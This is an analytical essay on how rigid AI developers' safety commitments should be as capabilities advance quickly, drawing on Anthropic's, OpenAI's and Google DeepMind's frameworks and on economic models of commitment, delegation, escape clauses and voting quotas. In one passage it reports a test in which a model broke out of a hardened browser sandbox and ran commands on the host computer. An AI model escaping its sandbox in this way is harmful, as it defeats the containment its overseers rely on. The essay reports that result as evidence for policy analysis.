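# How Binding AI Safety Commitments Should Be When Knowledge of the Risks Changes Quickly

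## AI safety commitments, how they are amended and how fast the evidence moves

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public statement of what it will do to keep its models from causing severe harm. Developers publish their commitments on the most serious risks in a policy generally called a safety framework. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

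OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Laws in California and the European Union now attach some duties to AI developers' safety frameworks, but each developer still writes its own framework and can rewrite it. If rewriting is easy, a developer may drop a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome, but if it is hard, the developer may have to keep a promise it made before it understood the risks. Economists and lawyers know this problem from constitutions, contracts and monetary policy, but with AI the facts behind a promise can change within months.

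### From capability threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm, the developer puts certain safeguards in place before proceeding. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere.

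Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, sets two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model to a High standard during development, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and have safeguards against misalignment (the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for) before using it widely inside the company.

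At OpenAI, several people help decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and what happens if it has. Staff run automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that count as a sign of danger, and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as trials by human experts. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard and state how they will measure whether the safeguard works. The group judges whether the whole package "sufficiently minimizes" the risk and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a designee decides.

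The upper threshold, "Critical", describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a single high-level instruction. In 2025 OpenAI did not yet know which safeguards would be sufficient for such a model, so it committed to halt further development until it had specified them. The commitment was strict but provisional, because OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

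Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off before a model reaches what it calls a Critical Capability Level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), however, lets the company choose the specific measures when a model reaches that level, in light of the threats at that time.

### Who may change the text

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic must record the differences in a change log and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Three smaller revisions followed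 by the end of May, and the change notes from Anthropic (2026) mention no change to this procedure.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it goes ahead with them. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rival models pose the same dangers anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the board can change the policy that contains this requirement after only consulting the Trust. On paper, if the Trust refused to approve a report, the board could remove the requirement for its approval. The trustees have indirect protection against this through their power over who sits on the board.

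At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them, and the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". The board has the last word at both companies, but Anthropic's text changes only if its board acts, while a change at OpenAI stands unless the board reverses it. OpenAI has promised to review its framework at least once a year, and the framework's clause on updates sets no notice period.

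Google DeepMind gives itself broader room to revise its framework. It says it may change its approach as it gains experience, will review the framework "periodically", and expects the text to "evolve substantially". Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists a new version roughly every seven to nine months. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added a section on governance. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomed the update overall but called that section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

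Anthropic and OpenAI each apply a single procedure to every change, so loosening a commitment requires no more approval than tightening it. Anthropic comes closest to treating the two differently in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The roadmap says Anthropic will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because the company failed to reach it.

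### Three meanings of "binding"

People may mean different things when they call a commitment binding. They may mean that the text is hard to change, because many people must agree or a notice period must run. They may also mean that the wording is precise enough for a reader to tell whether the developer has complied, or that a breach has serious consequences, such as fines, lost customers, resignations or embarrassment. Rigidity is how hard it is to change a commitment or get permission to depart from it. Precision and the consequences of a breach are separate matters, though both affect how useful rigidity is.

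A small episode at Anthropic shows that a precise commitment can still be easy to change. The company's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. The precise wording made the lapse visible, and the consequence was an admission on a web page. The new version of the policy, issued with that admission, lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic had a substantive reason for the change, which was that the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer tests.

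Developers seldom need to amend vaguely worded commitments, because they have room to interpret them. Google DeepMind can continue developing a model that has reached a critical level once it applies the recommended security, or once it "otherwise" assesses the existing security as adequate. OpenAI has similar latitude in judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It also has an escape clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

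A simple model ties the three properties together. Let *A* be what it costs a developer to amend a commitment, in board time, publicity and lost trust. Let *R* be the cost of reading the existing words more generously, and *B* the cost of breaking them openly. A developer that cares only about these costs will take the cheapest way out, so the commitment holds only as long as the cost of keeping it, *K*, satisfies

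*K* < min(*A*, *R*, *B*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would lose $10 million by amending a commitment, $40 million by reinterpreting it in its own favor and $200 million by openly breaching it. The developer will amend the commitment once keeping it costs more than $10 million, and doubling the penalty for breach would change nothing. If the cost of amendment rises to $300 million, the developer will keep the commitment until doing so costs more than $40 million, then reinterpret it. Only sharper wording, which makes reinterpretation harder, could then make the commitment more binding. Real developers may also keep promises because they believe in them, but people who call for "more binding" commitments still need to say which of the three costs is too low.

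The consequences of breaking a commitment are the hardest of the three to estimate. Anthropic has a channel for staff to report violations, updates its board on those reports every quarter and commissions an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern and promises to investigate. These arrangements make a concealed breach less likely, but none of them sets a fixed penalty for breaking a commitment openly.

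### How fast the evidence moves

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) used a stricter 80 per cent success rate and found a doubling time of 4.2 months.

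A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a review interval of *T* days. At the published rates, task length grows between reviews as follows.

| Doubling time | Review every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17-fold | 4.1-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 4.2 months (UK AI Security Institute) | 7.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
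| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |

Yearly review is common in regulation, and OpenAI chose that interval. Even at the slowest of these rates, the length of tasks that models can handle more than triples in a year. Anthropic's Risk Reports are three to six months apart, so task length grows about fourfold or less between reports.

Task length is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. The rates in the table therefore describe the period before models reached it, and the series cannot show whether the pace has risen or fallen since. Developers have had similar trouble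 measuring models against their own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are a second, independent indication of how fast the evidence moves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In early August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this assessment was preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. The evidence included a test in which Astra broke out of a hardened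 browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released Astra two days after the confirmation, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's designations went from High to Critical in about seven months. A company that reviewed its framework every January would have done so before the first event and again after the second, with a release in between. The interval calls for some caution because both designations are OpenAI's own, and "treated as High" is weaker than a finding that the model was High. It measures when OpenAI acted on its thresholds, and the underlying ability may have grown more evenly. For designing commitments, though, the relevant date is the one on which a developer has to act.

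### What speed does to a commitment

A fixed commitment soon becomes outdated when the evidence changes this quickly, and it can prove too strict as well as too lax. Anthropic's 2023 policy made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level it had chosen did not warrant them and replaced the trigger with a checkpoint for further testing. Developers have also disagreed about which dangers a framework should cover, so making their frameworks permanent would have locked in at least one mistake. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its own.

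OpenAI's framework had fallen behind events by the summer of 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Astra was released on 3 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

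Letting developers decide each case as it comes is risky, although OpenAI's conduct that August offers some support for it. By its own account, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer and accepted monitoring that used roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it watched over. Its framework had not specified those measures in advance. But the same discretion would also have allowed OpenAI to be careless. It had less than four weeks between its first formal suspicion about Astra and the release, when every day of delay had a downside and outsiders had little time to examine its reasoning. A wrong decision at that point is also worse than the same decision a year earlier, because the model can do more damage.

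In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone if its safeguards were not ready. It has argued that a developer acting alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek trade press, the limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows, and the proposal leaves open how to enforce them. Someone would still have to decide when confidence had grown enough, and at the present pace that decision would come up every few months. Rapid progress makes a limit set last year more likely to be wrong, but it also increases the damage a developer can do if no earlier limit constrains it.

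## Why a developer would bind itself, and how much discretion to leave

A year before a launch, an AI developer may sincerely plan strict safeguards for a model it has not built yet. Just before the launch, with customers waiting, it may prefer looser ones, even if it has learned nothing new about the danger. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan was best when it was made, but the planner no longer prefers it when the time comes to carry it out.

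*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even to a sensible planner who thinks ahead. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, it will pay for dams and levees to protect them. Builders expect this, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expect that policy will invent less.

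In both examples other people act early, on the strength of what they expect the planner to do later. Let *π*₂ be the planner's later decision, *x*₁ what other people do before it, *x*₂ what they do after it, and *S* the value of the outcome. A planner who waits, and then does what is best, takes *x*₁ as given and chooses *π*₂ so that

∂*S*/∂*π*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) = 0.

A planner who decides in advance adds a further term to the left-hand side:

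(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

People's expectations about a decision affect how they behave beforehand. The value of this effect is the change in their behaviour multiplied by what that change is worth. By the time the planner decides, the behaviour is in the past, so the planner has no reason to count the effect.

An AI developer may benefit from the trust of customers who build products on its models, engineers who join because of its safety policy, or legislators who hold off from regulating. Suppose, with invented figures, that this trust is worth $50 million to the developer, and that strict safeguards cost it $30 million in delay, after subtracting what it saves by avoiding accidents. If it can bind itself to the safeguards, it gains $20 million. Otherwise, just before launch, it will already have the trust and can save $30 million by loosening the safeguards.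 If people expect this, they will withhold their trust and the developer will gain nothing. The ability to bind itself is therefore worth $20 million to the developer, not counting the benefit to the public.

The argument works only if people act on the promise. If customers would sign anyway, the extra term is zero, and Kydland and Prescott's argument gives the developer no reason to bind itself. It might still do so because it expects to judge badly under pressure. Managers who have just watched a rival release a model may give the next quarter's revenue more weight than they would have thought right a year earlier.

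Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. That would be a very long delay in AI. Even at the slowest of METR's published rates, a doubling every 196 days, the length of task that models can handle grows about thirteenfold in two years. Kydland and Prescott also said that uncertainty was not the central issue of their essay, but it may be an AI developer's main reason to hesitate to bind itself. Just before a launch, the company is under more pressure than it was a year earlier, but it also knows far more about the model.

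### Delegating to a later self

Economists study this trade-off as the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. A principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. In the simplest version, the principal cannot pay the agent to behave well and can only limit which decisions the agent may take. Allowing more decisions makes better use of the agent's knowledge but also gives the agent more room to follow its own preference.

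The principal and the agent can be the same person's earlier and later selves. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a saver who expects to be tempted to overspend, but also to learn more about how much spending she really needs. If she bans all later choice, she prevents overspending but cannot respond to the news. Under fairly general conditions, her best policy is to set a minimum level of saving and leave herself free to choose above it. She should leave herself less freedom as the disagreement between her two selves grows relative to the spread of the possible news.

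The problem exists only because outsiders cannot verify the new information. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outside party could verify how much the saver needed, the saver could write a contract that set the right amount for every case, and temptation would do no harm. Similarly, where an independent tester can establish how dangerous an AI model is, a commitment can specify the safeguard for each finding, and the developer needs little discretion. Discretion is needed when only the company has the relevant knowledge.

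Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reached a similar answer for central banks. A central bank knows things about the economy that the public does not, but it is also tempted to stimulate the economy with unexpected inflation. They conclude that the best rule is a cap on inflation, below which the bank does as it likes. If the temptation is severe and the bank's private knowledge is unimportant, they conclude that it should have no discretion at all.

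### Where to put the floor

A simple version of Holmström's model, applied to a safety commitment, can be solved exactly. Let *θ* be the level of safeguard that an AI model turns out to need. A year before launch, *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *W*. The developer learns *θ* shortly before launch, and outsiders never do. In advance, the developer wants a safeguard level *s* equal to *θ*, and its loss from a miss is (*s* − *θ*)², so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. Just before launch, it prefers the lower level *θ* − *b*, where *b* measures the commercial pressure on it.

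Without a commitment, the developer always ends up *b* too low, and the loss is *b*². If it commits to one fixed level, the best choice is the middle of the range, *W*/2, and the expected loss is the variance of a uniform distribution, *W*²/12.

Now suppose the developer commits to a floor *f* and leaves itself free to choose any level above it. On the eve of the launch it picks *f* whenever *θ* is below *f* + *b*, and *θ* − *b* otherwise. The expected loss is

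*L*(*f*) = (1/*W*) × [ ∫₀^(*f*+*b*) (*f* − *θ*)² d*θ* + ∫_(*f*+*b*)^*W* *b*² d*θ* ]

= (1/*W*) × [ (*f*³ + *b*³)/3 + *b*²(*W* − *f* − *b*) ].

The derivative with respect to *f* is (*f*² − *b*²)/*W*. It is negative while *f* is below *b* and positive above, so the best floor is *f* = *b*. Putting this back into the formula gives an expected loss of

*b*² − 4*b*³/(3*W*).

A floor at *b* binds whenever the model needs a level between 0 and 2*b*. The average need in those cases is *b*, so the floor equals the level a careful developer would pick knowing only that the floor would bind. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the same condition for a more general theoretical model in which the agent wants too much instead of too little, so the principal sets a cap. They credit Holmström with the proof that, under the assumptions used here, no other set of permitted choices does better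 than a single unbroken range.

Once 2*b* reaches *W*, the floor binds in every case, so the developer has no discretion left and the loss under the floor is *W*²/12, the same as with one fixed level. Discretion is therefore worth having only if *b* is below *W*/2. With *W* = 1, the expected losses are as follows.

| Pressure *b* | No commitment | One fixed level | Floor at *b* | Cases left to the developer |
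|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | none |

At a pressure of 0.1, a fixed level produces almost ten times the loss of the floor, because the developer can't use anything it learns before the launch. The floor reduces the loss by only 13 per cent compared with making no commitment, so a developer under so little pressure hardly needs to bind itself. At 0.5, leaving the developer free produces three times the loss of fixing the level, and allowing any discretion doesn't reduce the loss.

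The middle row matters most for the argument about AI commitments. If the only options are to trust the developer or to fix the safeguards in advance, then fixing them is better at a pressure of 0.3, since 0.0833 is less than 0.09. But a floor is much better than either. Leaving out the floor leads to the same mistake at any pressure between about 0.29*W*, where complete freedom becomes worse than a fixed level, and 0.5*W*.

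The developer should decide for itself in a share 1 − 2*b*/*W* of cases, so the right amount of discretion depends only on the ratio of *b* to *W*. Wider uncertainty (a larger *W*) favours discretion, and stronger commercial pressure (a larger *b*) favours rigidity. Fast progress in AI probably increases both, because it makes next year's models harder to foresee and a month's delay more expensive. People who argue that fast progress calls for flexible commitments consider its effect on *W* but overlook its effect on *b*. If *W* doubled from 1 to 2 while *b* rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the developer's share of cases should fall from 80 per cent to 50.

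A floor also holds up better than a fixed level when conditions change. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and models become more dangerous than expected, moving the range of needs from 0–1 to 0.5–1.5. The old floor of 0.1 no longer binds, and the loss rises slightly, to 0.01. A developer held to the old fixed level of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.33. An outdated floor does most harm when it is too high. With *b* still at 0.1, a floor mistakenly set at 0.6 in the original range produces a loss of 0.075, almost as large as the loss with no discretion.

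### What the model leaves out

Under squared losses, an excess of protection is as bad as a shortfall of the same size, but few people think of severe AI risks that way. Suppose a shortfall counts *k* times as heavily. The derivative of the loss then becomes (*f*² − *kb*²)/*W*, and the best floor rises to *b*√*k*. With *k* = 9 and *b* = 0.1, the floor rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The developer should lose all discretion once *b* reaches *W*/(1 + √*k*), which for *k* = 9 is a quarter of the range instead of half. A developer that takes catastrophe seriously should therefore give up its discretion at a much lower level of commercial pressure than the simple model implies.

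The model also assumes that the developer knows exactly what is needed by the time it has to decide. If part of the need remains hidden from everyone, that part adds the same amount to the loss under every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is better. *W* therefore measures only what the developer will learn before it decides, and general ignorance about AI is not a reason to leave discretion. Anthropic has already found it harder to judge whether its models can automate AI research. If developers will know little more at launch than they did a year earlier, they gain little by waiting to decide.

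Testing also costs money, and a developer whose commitment already fixes every safeguard has less reason to pay for it, because the results cannot change what the developer does. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to work to learn the facts, and the principal can make it work harder by forbidding the choice it would make if it learned nothing, along with similar choices. A safety framework could likewise rule out the intermediate safeguards that a developer would adopt on a guess. The developer would then have to apply heavy safeguards or do the testing that justifies light ones. Some bias in the agent can even help the principal in this model, because the principal loses less by punishing an agent that stays uninformed.

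Nobody knows *b* accurately, not even the developer a year ahead, but this may matter less than it seems. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* considers a principal who does not know the agent's preferences and could offer different agents different amounts of freedom. If the principal dislikes large misses strongly enough, the best policy is still to set the same limit for every agent. A single range does depend on some agreement between the two sides, however. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that it is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

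The calculation covers a single launch, but a developer launches many models and learns something from each about the next. Halac and Yared study governments whose private news persists from one period to the next, which is closer to an AI company's position, but the value of learning over time needs separate treatment. The model also includes only losses that the developer itself would have recognised in advance. If the developer already ignored harm to other people when it made the commitment, the commitment will be too weak even if it perfectly restrains the developer later.

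### Paying to leave

An escape clause lets the developer depart from a commitment under stated conditions. It adds a fourth way out, with cost *E*, to the three compared earlier (amending, reinterpreting and breaking the commitment). The developer keeps its commitment only while doing so costs less than the least costly of the four.

Susanne Lohmann (1992) examined what happens when a government can break a commitment but suffers a loss by doing so. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, and can overrule the banker if it accepts that loss. Overruling is worth the loss only in an extreme crisis, when the banker gives way to avoid being overruled. As *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes it, the bank therefore responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

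The floor model shows how high the price of leaving should be. Suppose the developer may go below the floor if it bears a cost *E*, measured in the same units as its losses. Staying at the floor costs the launch-eve developer (*f* − *θ* + *b*)², so it leaves when *f* − *θ* + *b* exceeds √*E*. The careful developer of a year before would want it to leave only when the floor is more than *b* too high, that is, when *f* − *θ* exceeds *b*. The two agree if √*E* = 2*b*, so the right price is

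*E* = 4*b*².

If commercial pressure triples, the price of leaving should rise ninefold.

Take *W* = 1 and *b* = 0.1 again, and suppose the developer has mistakenly set its floor at 0.4 instead of 0.1. Without an escape clause, the expected loss is 0.0267, three times what it should be. With an exit penalty of 0.04, the developer leaves whenever the model needs less than 0.3, and the loss returns to 0.0087. If the floor had been set correctly, the developer would never have used the exit. An escape clause with the right penalty therefore protects a developer against having misjudged the risks, and that penalty does not depend on the size of the mistake.

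The figure of 0.0087 assumes that somebody else receives the penalty. If the penalty is wasted effort instead, the expected loss is 0.0207, which is still better than a rigid floor in the wrong place. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that a principal who cannot use money may do best by attaching pointless paperwork to certain choices. Their later *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of Amador and colleagues' results and finds that such waste can be part of the saver's best plan even when she faces only two possible situations. An AI developer can require useful work instead. If it has to publish its evidence before lowering a safeguard, the effort deters frivolous departures and the evidence informs outsiders.

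Maurice Obstfeld warned about escape clauses in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1996). Members of the European Monetary System promised to hold their exchange rates steady but could change them if they accepted the political damage. Such an arrangement can work better than a permanently fixed rate, but it can also turn out far worse. When investors expect a devaluation, defending the currency becomes more painful, and the government may devalue for that reason alone. A shift in expectations can then look like a sudden speculative attack.

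Rival AI developers could get into the same position. Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping its safeguards costs a developer $20 million if its rivals expect it to keep them. If they expect it to loosen them, they hurry their own releases to get ahead, and keeping the safeguards costs it $80 million. With an exit price of $50 million, the developer keeps its safeguards when its rivals believe it will and drops them when they believe it won't, although the model is equally dangerous in both cases. With a price above $80 million it would keep them whatever its rivals expected, and with a price below $20 million it would always drop them. So a moderate exit price, which looks like a sensible compromise, leaves the safeguards most exposed to a change in what rivals expect.

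The comparison with currencies has limits. Investors can attack a currency within hours, but a rival developer needs months to prepare a model and may hurry for reasons unrelated to any escape clause. The warning applies best to clauses that rivals' behaviour triggers.

### Three escape clauses

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. The example given was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities, and would present its case to the public as far as possible.

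The second policy, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge how much risk AI systems, including its own, posed, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

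OpenAI's April 2025 clause also concerns rivals, but it requires OpenAI to confirm that a rival's dangerous model exists, whereas Anthropic could act on the expectation of one. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

The 2023 clause would have been hard for Anthropic to use. The company would have had to make its case to officials who could object, and describe an emergency that journalists and governments could check. Commercial pressure alone, such as a competitor's successful product launch, could hardly have qualified. The clause came close to Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies.

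Anthropic would have given up much less by using the 2024 clause. Admitting that its own models add to a serious risk would be embarrassing, but a company that already speaks openly about the dangers of AI would lose little by it. Lobbying for regulation costs money, but Anthropic might well have spent that money anyway, in which case the expense would not have deterred it from using the clause. The clause also set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards.

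OpenAI would face different difficulties. It might struggle to confirm that a rival's safeguards were inadequate, because rivals keep the details private, and a public accusation could start a dispute in which the rival examined OpenAI's safeguards in return. The duty to remain more protective than the rival sets a second, lower minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on how protective the rival's are. If several developers adopted the same clause, the minimum for all of them would be set by the least careful company with a comparably dangerous model, plus whatever margin each chose to keep. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

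A rival's release is an awkward trigger for leaving a commitment, because commercial pressure is greatest when a competitor has just launched something powerful without waiting. Under the formula, the penalty for leaving should rise with the square of that pressure, yet the 2024 and 2025 clauses let a developer leave at that moment. The release may also give the developer a good reason to leave. If the public can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict safeguards on the developer's own model prevent less harm, so the level worth insisting on may fall. Outsiders can't directly observe whether the developer is responding to this reason or to commercial pressure. The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge.

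Since the difficulty of abandoning a commitment matters most at such moments, ideally someone other than the company's managers would control it. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes some way towards this, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies mainly on the dangers of rivals' models. Getting the trustees' consent is harder than making a public statement. However, a developer decides how hard its own commitments are to abandon, and has a reason to make it easy. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observed that policymakers hold back from strong commitments largely because of the consequences of breaking them. The developers that expect the most pressure have the greatest need for commitments that are hard to abandon, but they also have the most to lose by making them.

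## The costs of agreement and the costs of a bad change

A developer can make a commitment harder to abandon by requiring more people to agree before the text changes. An executive who can amend a safety framework alone may remove a safeguard after one bad week, but if ten people must all agree, one holdout can keep a mistake in force for years. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), worked out how a group should choose between these extremes. They wrote about governments, but their method applies to any group that has to choose a rule for making decisions.

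*The Calculus of Consent* considers one member who must choose a voting rule before knowing which questions will come up. The member expects two kinds of cost under any rule. External costs come from decisions that others make against the member's interest. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and delay needed to reach the required agreement.

### Two cost curves

The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* draws each cost as a curve. Let *N* be the size of the group and *k* the number who must agree before it can act. External costs are highest at *k* = 1, when any member can act in everyone's name. In the chapter's example, any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street at the expense of all the taxpayers. Each resident weighs the whole benefit of a smooth street against a small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. As *k* rises, fewer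 decisions go against any given member. At *k* = *N*, each member can veto anything harmful to him, so the expected external cost is zero.

Decision costs rise with *k*, the number of votes required, slowly at first and then steeply. If a group of ten needs six votes and one member asks too much for his, the others can turn to somebody else. If it needs all ten, each member can hold out for the entire gain from the agreement, because the others can't replace his vote. Buchanan and Tullock thought the costs of unanimity in a large group might approach infinity, counting the value of the bargains the group never makes.

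The best rule for the member is the *k* with the lowest sum of the two costs. Above that *k*, requiring one more vote adds more to the costs of bargaining and delay than it takes off the cost of bad decisions.

Buchanan and Tullock distinguish between letting any member act for the group, which is the left-hand end of the curve, and giving that power to one named person. The named person expects no external costs, and the others expect lower external costs than if anyone could act. OpenAI's procedure, in which the chief executive or a designee decides and the board can reverse the decision, is of the second type.

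### Why unanimity is the benchmark

*The Rule of Unanimity* explains why a rational member would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Under any smaller quota, some people may have to accept a decision they could not prevent, without compensation. Economists describe the harm from factory smoke blowing over neighbours' houses in the same way. Under unanimity, a change passes only if everyone expects to gain from it, or if the winners pay the losers enough to win their consent.

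Any quota short of unanimity is therefore justified only by the cost of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock count majority rule among these "practical expedients". A 51 per cent quota would be the natural choice only if one of the two cost curves bent sharply at the halfway point, and they know of no reason why either should.

They also expect a group's quotas to vary with the kind of decision. Where a decision could take away established rights, a member may lose so much that he will accept long delays in return for a near-veto. For routine public services, a lower quota will do. They give the example of a zoning rule in some American towns, under which a fifth of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the local plan, so in effect four-fifths must consent. This is much easier to get than unanimous consent, because an owner who holds out for more money cannot be sure that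 enough neighbours will join the protest.

Group size also matters. A simple majority means 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000, so small groups can more easily require a larger share to agree. The bodies that amend safety frameworks are very small, which makes a high quota more practical for them than for a legislature. Their frameworks also contain both minor and serious commitments, yet Anthropic and OpenAI each use one procedure for every amendment, whether it concerns the interval between tests or the safeguards on a model that could help with a large attack. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies that changing those safeguards should require wider agreement than changing the test interval.

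### A committee of ten

Suppose a developer lets ten people, drawn from its board, its safety staff and outside the company, amend its safety framework. Let *k* be the number who must agree to a change. Using invented figures, let the external cost that a member expects be 100(1 − *k*/10)² and the decision cost be 0.5*k*².

| Members who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
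| 1 | 81 | 0.5 | 81.5 |
| 3 | 49 | 4.5 | 53.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 7 | 9 | 24.5 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The total cost is lowest when seven members must agree. A quota of six or eight is nearly as good, so the committee doesn't need to estimate its costs very accurately. But letting any one member amend the framework more than doubles the total.

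If models start to change every month, a delay of a few weeks does more harm, because the framework is out of date for a larger part of its life. If this doubles the decision cost, the best quota falls from seven to five. But a mistaken amendment also does more harm when models are more capable. If only the external cost doubles, the best quota rises to eight. If both costs double, it stays at seven.

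In general, if external costs grow by a factor *e* and decision costs by a factor *d*, the lowest point of the total is at

*k* = 20*e*/(2*e* + *d*),

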